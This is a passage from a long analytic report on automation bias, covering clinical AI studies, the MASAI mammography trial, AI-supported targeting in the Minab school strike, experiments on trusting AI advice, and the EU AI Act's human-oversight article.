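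The result shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong AI advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show that the training was useless. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors who received partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

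Experience seems to help more than it did in the flight simulator, though not enough. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

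### A second opinion from other models

A newer trial, led by the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, tests a way to reduce the problem without more training. DecenTrialz's register entry *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, updated in March 2026, listed the trial as still recruiting, with 50 participants planned. Doctors again judge six written cases, this time with recommendations from a model like the newer ChatGPT-5.1. One group sees only the recommendations. The other also sees information about the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured signal showing how much confidence the recommendation deserves.

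The two additions correspond to the two parts of calibrated trust. Doctors can use the accuracy figure to judge how much to rely on the model in general, and the signal is supposed to help them recognize when to rely on it less. Because the same doctors receive both, the trial will not be able to separate their effects.

Other language models could supply such a signal. Different models make partly different mistakes, so if other models doubt a diagnosis, the doctor has a reason to look again. How well this works depends on how often the models are wrong together. Suppose three other models check each diagnosis, each misses 20% of the wrong ones, and the doctor sees a reassuring colour unless a model objects. If the models' failures are independent, fewer than one in 100 wrong diagnoses will get a reassuring colour. But if the same misleading symptom fools all three, 20 in 100 will. Joint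 defaults made the senior tranche of a CDO risky in the same way.

Planted errors probably make such a signal look better than it would be in a clinic. When researchers replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, another model that can solve the case will give a different answer. ChatGPT's own mistakes tend to come in cases that are hard or misleading for language models in general, so other models are more likely to agree with it. A hospital that wants to use such a signal should first test it on real cases that the main model got wrong. It should also count false alarms, because if the warning colour often appears next to correct advice, doctors will either reject good diagnoses or stop looking at the colour.

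### When pathologists change a correct answer

Researchers can learn little from deliberate errors about the mistakes a working AI system makes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working system instead. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate before they test a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Pathologists usually make the estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

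The experts first judged the images without the AI, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds they had limited time for half of the images. The researchers had trained the AI on only one of the three image collections, so it was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Such errors often occur when a hospital's slides differ from the training data.

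The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the AI. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from it. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common type of DNA test requires.

The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, or about 39 of 560 if every expert completed every image. Most of those 560 could not have counted as automation bias, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When experts had the correct answer and then saw wrong advice, they must therefore have given up their answer more than 7% of the time, possibly much more. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person gave up six of twelve correct answers after wrong advice, but as a share of all cases that is only 6%. Rosbach and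 colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, but such rates are comparable only if the AI systems were wrong about equally often.

Some of the 7% may have nothing to do with the AI. An expert estimating by eye may say 27% one day and 23% two weeks later, even without any advice. A third group of images that the experts judged twice without help would have shown how often this happens.

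Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more frequent. When experts in a hurry gave up a correct answer, their new estimate was further from the truth, apparently because they moved closer to the AI's figure.

As in the experiments on algorithm appreciation, the researchers measured how much weight people gave to the advice. Experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. They gave it more under time pressure, but still slightly less than their own. Suppose an expert first says 30%, which is correct, and the AI says 10%. If the expert weights both equally, the new estimate is 20%, and the sample falls below the threshold for the DNA test. This estimate is wrong, even though the expert did not blindly accept the AI's answer and may feel they have struck a sensible compromise.

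Experts who had practiced longer or were more confident when working alone relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. A doctor's stated confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that they have checked it.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

Not all doctors tend to favour the AI's answer. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four earlier experiments with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In each experiment, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The largest experiment, on endoscopy, had 274 participants. The one on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, had 21, and the one on X-rays of the spine had only seven, all orthopaedists.

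| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Share of these matching answers that were wrong | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Decisions with AI needed to avoid one error | 12 | 6 | 5 | 19 |

The automation bias ratio compares how often clinicians abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The self-anchoring ratio compares how often they kept a wrong answer despite good advice with how often they corrected it. Both are ratios of odds, and a value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

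The rates of agreement in the first row look similar, but the clinicians behaved very differently. Those reading MRI scans almost never gave up a right answer because of the AI, but they also ignored it when it could have helped, keeping roughly seven wrong answers for every one they corrected. The orthopaedists, by contrast, accepted most of the good advice. Campagner and colleagues single out the ECG readers for over-reliance, since they had the highest automation bias ratio and more than a quarter of the answers they shared with the AI were wrong. But their ratio was 0.30, well below 1, so they still kept a right answer far more often than they gave it up.

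The ECG readers also gained the most, avoiding one error for every five decisions. They were right 56% of the time on their own and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time, so following it was often a good idea. The MRI readers were right 79% of the time on their own, so they had less to gain. A hospital that counted only the wrong answers that readers shared with the AI would have tried to make the ECG readers more sceptical, even though the MRI readers were rejecting more good advice. A general warning about automation bias would probably have made the MRI readers less accurate.

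These differences may not be due to specialty, because the experiments also varied in the AI's accuracy, the difficulty of the cases and the explanations on the screen. In the ECG experiment, the researchers deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or partly irrelevant. Only seven orthopaedists took part, with 12 X-rays each, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the results. Still, the rates vary so widely that one clinic's rate of overtrust is a poor guide to another's, and a hospital needs to measure the rate among its own doctors.

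### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Relying on AI may also affect doctors when they work without it, because they practise a skill less or get used to waiting for a prompt. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can analyse the video and draw a box around a suspected growth.

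Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The AI was automatically on for some days and off for others, so the centres still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

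This was an observational study of old records. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and there were no centres without it for comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal, Zhou (2025) notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

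The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But another result fits a change in patients just as well as a loss of skill. In the examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the rate for the same patients would have been about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% in the unassisted group. Either the doctors had become worse and the AI made up part of the loss, or the later patients had less to detect.

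Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. It was largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, where the rate fell by 12 points from 39.7%. A more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one even if nothing else changes. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, stayed the same.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a milder reading even if the drop is real. They distinguish automation bias, a mistake about the patient in front of the doctor, from "skill reallocation", a slow shift of effort away from the task the tool performs. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths may spend more time making sure that the camera sees every fold. This becomes dangerous if the AI is unavailable or wrong and the doctor can no longer do the job alone. They suggest that hospitals schedule regular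 work with the AI off and record performance with and without it separately. In reply to them and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a source of hypotheses, not a definite answer.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change in how well either group worked without AI.

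The trial does not refute the Polish result. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had a year or more of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they measured performance after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors might look less carefully while they are used to prompts and recover once the prompts stop. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports no decline at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. A short-lived effect in some clinics is still possible, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak.

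### The Swedish breast screening trial

The case for using AI in medicine rests on randomised trials with real patients. For colonoscopy, Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this difference is artificial, because doctors used to the AI may have done worse than normal in the comparison group. Zhou finds this hard to judge without knowing which of those doctors had used AI before. A three-month trial of the software at Zhou's own hospital brought no improvement, and the hospital did not keep it. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review.

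The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one with AI. In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software also helped them detect suspicious areas. The final analysis covers 105,915 women.

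| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez compiled these results from the trial's separate publications. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so finding more cancers did not raise the rate of false alarms.

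Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some are new, but others are cancers that the screening missed, so the interval cancer rate is the best available check on whether radiologists relied too much on the AI. The trial's latest results, published in January 2026, show 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, with about 82 cases compared with 93 in the other group. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the results do not establish a reduction, although ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as established. The trial showed that the rate with AI was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test.

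The sensitivity figures also require caution. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%. Sensitivity rose almost entirely because screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the women, and treating those would do more harm than good. A later round of screening could help to identify which cancers the AI had merely found earlier, because those should be missing from that round. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

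The Swedish trial MASAI is nevertheless better evidence about overtrust than any experiment with planted errors, because its results include the harm overtrust causes. If radiologists overlooked cancers because the AI had rated an examination as low-risk, those cancers are among the interval cancers. Radiologists probably did miss some cancers this way. In a small British experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that had missed all of them. In MASAI, AI helped radiologists find more cancers than it may have led them to miss.

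Success in screening does not guarantee success in diagnosis generally. In a trial also covered by the review, 50 American physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so some of the doctors evidently had a better answer available and did not use it. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily check a box on a mammogram by looking at the spot, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. This would explain both the unused advice in this trial and the errors doctors accepted in Pakistan, but nobody has tested it directly, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

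### From vulnerability to net harm

Experiments with planted errors show what doctors do when the AI is wrong. Whether patients are better or worse off also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in these experiments researchers choose that rate for convenience. Half of the cases in the 2025 Pakistani trial had errors because a trial with one error in 50 cases would have needed far more doctors.

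The trial's figures can show how much this matters. Its doctors named the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice, and roughly 28.8 points less often with wrong advice, if the whole gap came from the cases with planted errors. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, their expected accuracy is:

accuracy with AI = 90.5% − 28.8% × e

Suppose the same doctors would be right 80% of the time without AI. This number is invented, because the trial had no such group.

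| Share of cases with wrong advice | Accuracy with AI | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.1% | +9.1 points |
| 20% | 84.7% | +4.7 points |
| 50%, as in the trial | 76.1% | −3.9 points |

The AI does more good than harm if it is wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases. If the doctors would be right 88% of the time without the AI, that limit falls to about 9%. Doctors who are equally vulnerable to wrong advice can therefore benefit greatly from the AI or do worse overall with it, and a hospital cannot predict which from the trial alone.

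The calculation assumes that doctors catch the same share of errors however rare they are. That may be wrong. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, people watch a system less closely the longer it goes without a visible failure. Doctors whose AI is wrong once in 50 cases might therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the doctors in the trial did, though they would also see far fewer errors. Real errors also tend to occur in difficult cases, which the doctor might have misdiagnosed anyway. And a simple count treats all mistakes alike, although a missed heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. If a hospital weighted mistakes by severity, it might find that a system with a good average does harm overall.

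All of this requires knowing how often the AI is wrong on the hospital's own patients, and hospitals have used systems without finding out. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out either figure, although the hospitals' records would have shown both.

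## AI-supported targeting and the Minab school strike

Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model had records that could have exposed its mistakes, but a military that bombs a building in an enemy country may never learn who was inside, and it can keep what it does learn secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using an AI-supported system called Maven to help choose targets that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months later the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Most of what the public knows about what went wrong therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

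### What Maven does and who approves a target

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can use it to list possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The system can also suggest which weapons to use.

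Since late 2024, the system has included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

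Maven saves a great deal of labour. Before the war, an Army unit with 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

People still approve the targets. A fixed site such as a naval base is normally a "deliberate" target, which the military selects well in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the first two of these steps from interviews with former military officials, and the Turkish outlet Harici describes the third:

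1. Analysts add the site to a target list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Military lawyers can examine the list.
2. In the day or two before a strike, reviewers look at the target again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail.
3. A senior officer approves the target before it goes on a strike list.

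### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

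US military records still listed the building as a Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and they used seven-year-old imagery, The Decoder reports, citing the *Los Angeles Times* and *The New York Times*. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Kaine (2026), a US senator, asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns and what happens to a target after they do.

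According to Harici, the military was years behind schedule in moving its target data from an old database to a new one, and both systems also gave commanders a more general warning that information needed updating before use. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

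According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

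The provincial governor told an Iranian news agency quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead, along with 95 wounded. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

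### Old data, haste or automation bias

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide whether to strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. In March, officials told The New York Times that ordinary human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software could have compared satellite images or found the school through an internet search.

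These statements are compatible with automation bias, in which a person accepts bad advice. The person who made the final decision may not have made it carefully. Reports of overreliance can also exaggerate Maven's role. The headline of a French account of Bloomberg's investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, but the article's summary lists excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing causes.

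Old data explains why the school was in the database as a military site, and planners without any AI could have chosen it for the same reason. But old data doesn't fully explain the strike, because the database showed that its information needed updating, and a senior officer had to approve the target despite that. If CNN's sources are right, commanders ignored a correct automated warning. Ignoring it would be disuse, the neglect of automation, while trusting Maven's recommendation too much is misuse. Commanders who wanted a long list of targets quickly had a motive for both mistakes, since Maven's recommendations lengthened the list and heeding the warnings would have slowed the work.

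The pace was certainly extreme. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. If a team of 20 people spent half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets, every member would have to work for 25 hours. However, the military had years to check a building that an analyst had flagged in 2019. The more relevant rush may have come just before the war, when planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, according to *The Washington Post*'s reporting in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

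Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. US commanders in Vietnam made a similar mistake when they measured progress by counting enemy dead. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

To show that automation bias contributed to the strike, investigators would have to establish what the reviewers saw and how they treated similar targets. Opinions from people involved in the review, such as those Bloomberg reported, are a reason to look for the bias but don't measure it. The military's records should show which targets Maven recommended and which ones analysts proposed without it. Investigators could compare how often officers approved targets with out-of-date information in each group.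 The targets would have to be of similar type and importance, because officers may approve important targets more readily and Maven may rank them higher. A higher approval rate for Maven's recommendations would point to overtrust in Maven. If the rates were equal, pressure to approve everything would be a better explanation.

These explanations call for different remedies. Training reviewers to question Maven would do little good if their commanders had already decided to accept old data. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected combatants in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to check each person it named. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use instead reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. In that case, an operator could follow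 the rules, show no automation bias and still approve many wrong targets.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Controlled experiments can measure what the reporting on Minab cannot. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The samples represented the adult population in seven of the countries and city-dwellers in China and Russia. The experiment worked as follows:

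1. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images and learned after each one whether they had been right.
2. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the image hidden.
3. After most answers, they received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Whether the advice was right was random.
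4. They could then keep their answer or change it.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

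| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| – when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
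| – when the adviser was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The paper does not explain why its two sets of switching rates differ, but in both, the public changed their answers at least 1.6 times as often as the cadets. Neither group was clearly more willing to follow an AI than a human analyst, which matches what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among Dutch civil servants.

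The rates in the last row look low because only about half of those rounds had wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, and suggest that military education and AI training may explain this.

Another possible reason is low skill. A practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer when a supposedly trained adviser disagrees. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five images are a crude measure of skill.

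Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure seems to result from how they counted. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 524 rounds in total. The paper's total of 516 is close to this, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice. The 45% is therefore weak evidence of how often people distrusted the AI.

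Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibrated trust, but the cadets were trusting a description, since that adviser was right no more often than the other one in the experiment. Trusting a description is sensible if it comes from tests on the task at hand, but an officer can't learn from a system's good test results how old the record on a particular building is.

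The comparison has other limits. The cadets took part three years later than the public, when chatbots had made AI far more familiar, and they were all American, while the public came from nine countries. The training was not randomly assigned. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they had no commander pressing them for more targets. In the easier rounds, they could also check the advice against the image in front of them. According to Albergotti, reviewers at Minab with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. The experiment offers encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice when the right answer is visible, but that is only part of the problem.

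Ignoring a correct system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). Engineers had trained Maven's AI on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. If Maven makes targeting more accurate, strikes that use it should harm fewer civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm.

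The second finding fairly challenges the claim that Maven protects civilians. The first doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because US strikes also became more frequent at about the same time, after President Trump loosened the rules for them in parts of Somalia in March 2017. Suppose a military carries out 20 strikes in the two years before it adopts an AI system and kills ten civilians, then carries out 60 in the next two years and kills 24. Deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The lower rate wouldn't show that the AI helped, either, because the military might have attacked more remote places in the second period, or investigators might have found a smaller share of the deaths.

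The US military keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it, but the military could. The best comparison would be between similar strikes in the same months, which might be possible if different units received the system at different times. The military would also have to count all strikes, because a system that makes each strike slightly safer for civilians can still increase civilian deaths if it leads commanders to carry out many more.

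Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. The detection would still have counted as a success in a test of vehicle detection.

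### New checks on old intelligence

Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts receive more information from public sources, and the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike are stricter. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

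There is a good case for these checks, because the evidence that the building was a school was on the internet, and a program can look up thousands of sites in the time a person needs for a few. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. Lewis also warned that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up an old type of error, in which nobody questions a false assumption.

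The main objection to an AI check is that the military already had automated warnings before the strike, and commanders bypassed them. Suppose an AI check examines 1,000 proposed targets, ten of which are civilian sites. If it flags 80% of the civilian sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it produces 107 flags, of which only eight are correct. A hurried commander might treat the flags as a nuisance. Two civilian sites would also go unflagged, and reviewers might look at them less carefully because the AI had found nothing wrong. The missed sites would likely be places that leave few traces online, such as a village clinic without a website.

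False alarms do little harm when the target is a building, though, because it will still be there after the check. Central Command could therefore turn the warning about old data into a block, so that no fixed site goes on a strike list until someone has examined recent images of it. An officer overriding the block would have to sign for it and give a reason. Mobile missile launchers would need a different rule, since they can leave before anyone finishes checking. A block would also require enough analysts, including the civilian-harm specialists whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, and commanders would have to accept a shorter strike list on the first day of a war.

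The military also needs to find out whether the new checks work. In exercises, Central Command could add known schools and clinics to the lists and count how many of these sites reviewers approve with and without the AI's help. Lewis said that what matters most with real strikes is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen. One US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews from that investigation, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

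## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for many of the AI systems that affect people's lives, and it mentions automation bias by name. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risks. Article 14 does not apply yet, because in July 2026 EU legislators postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. Organisations that will have to comply therefore have about a year to find out which forms of oversight work.

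### Which systems the duty covers

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use. An annex to the Act lists these uses, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, policing and border control. The European Commission gives the examples of software that examines visa applications or prepares court rulings. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Applied to systems like those in the earlier cases, the rules work out roughly as follows:

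| System | Does Article 14 cover it? | Start date for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| A score that selects welfare applications for investigation | Very likely, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| A score that helps decide who gets a loan | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that reads mammograms | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| A bank's model of its own trading losses | No, because the annex does not list it | – |
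| Dividing a yearly income by 26, as in Robodebt | Probably not, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out fixed rules that people wrote | – |
| AI used only for military targeting | No, because the Act exempts military systems | – |

The Act therefore probably misses Robodebt despite the harm it did, a weakness it shares with the US banking guidance of April 2026.

### What overseers must be able to do

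Article 14 has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as they stood on 27 July 2026. Under the first, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The second states the aim, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The fourth lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

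- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
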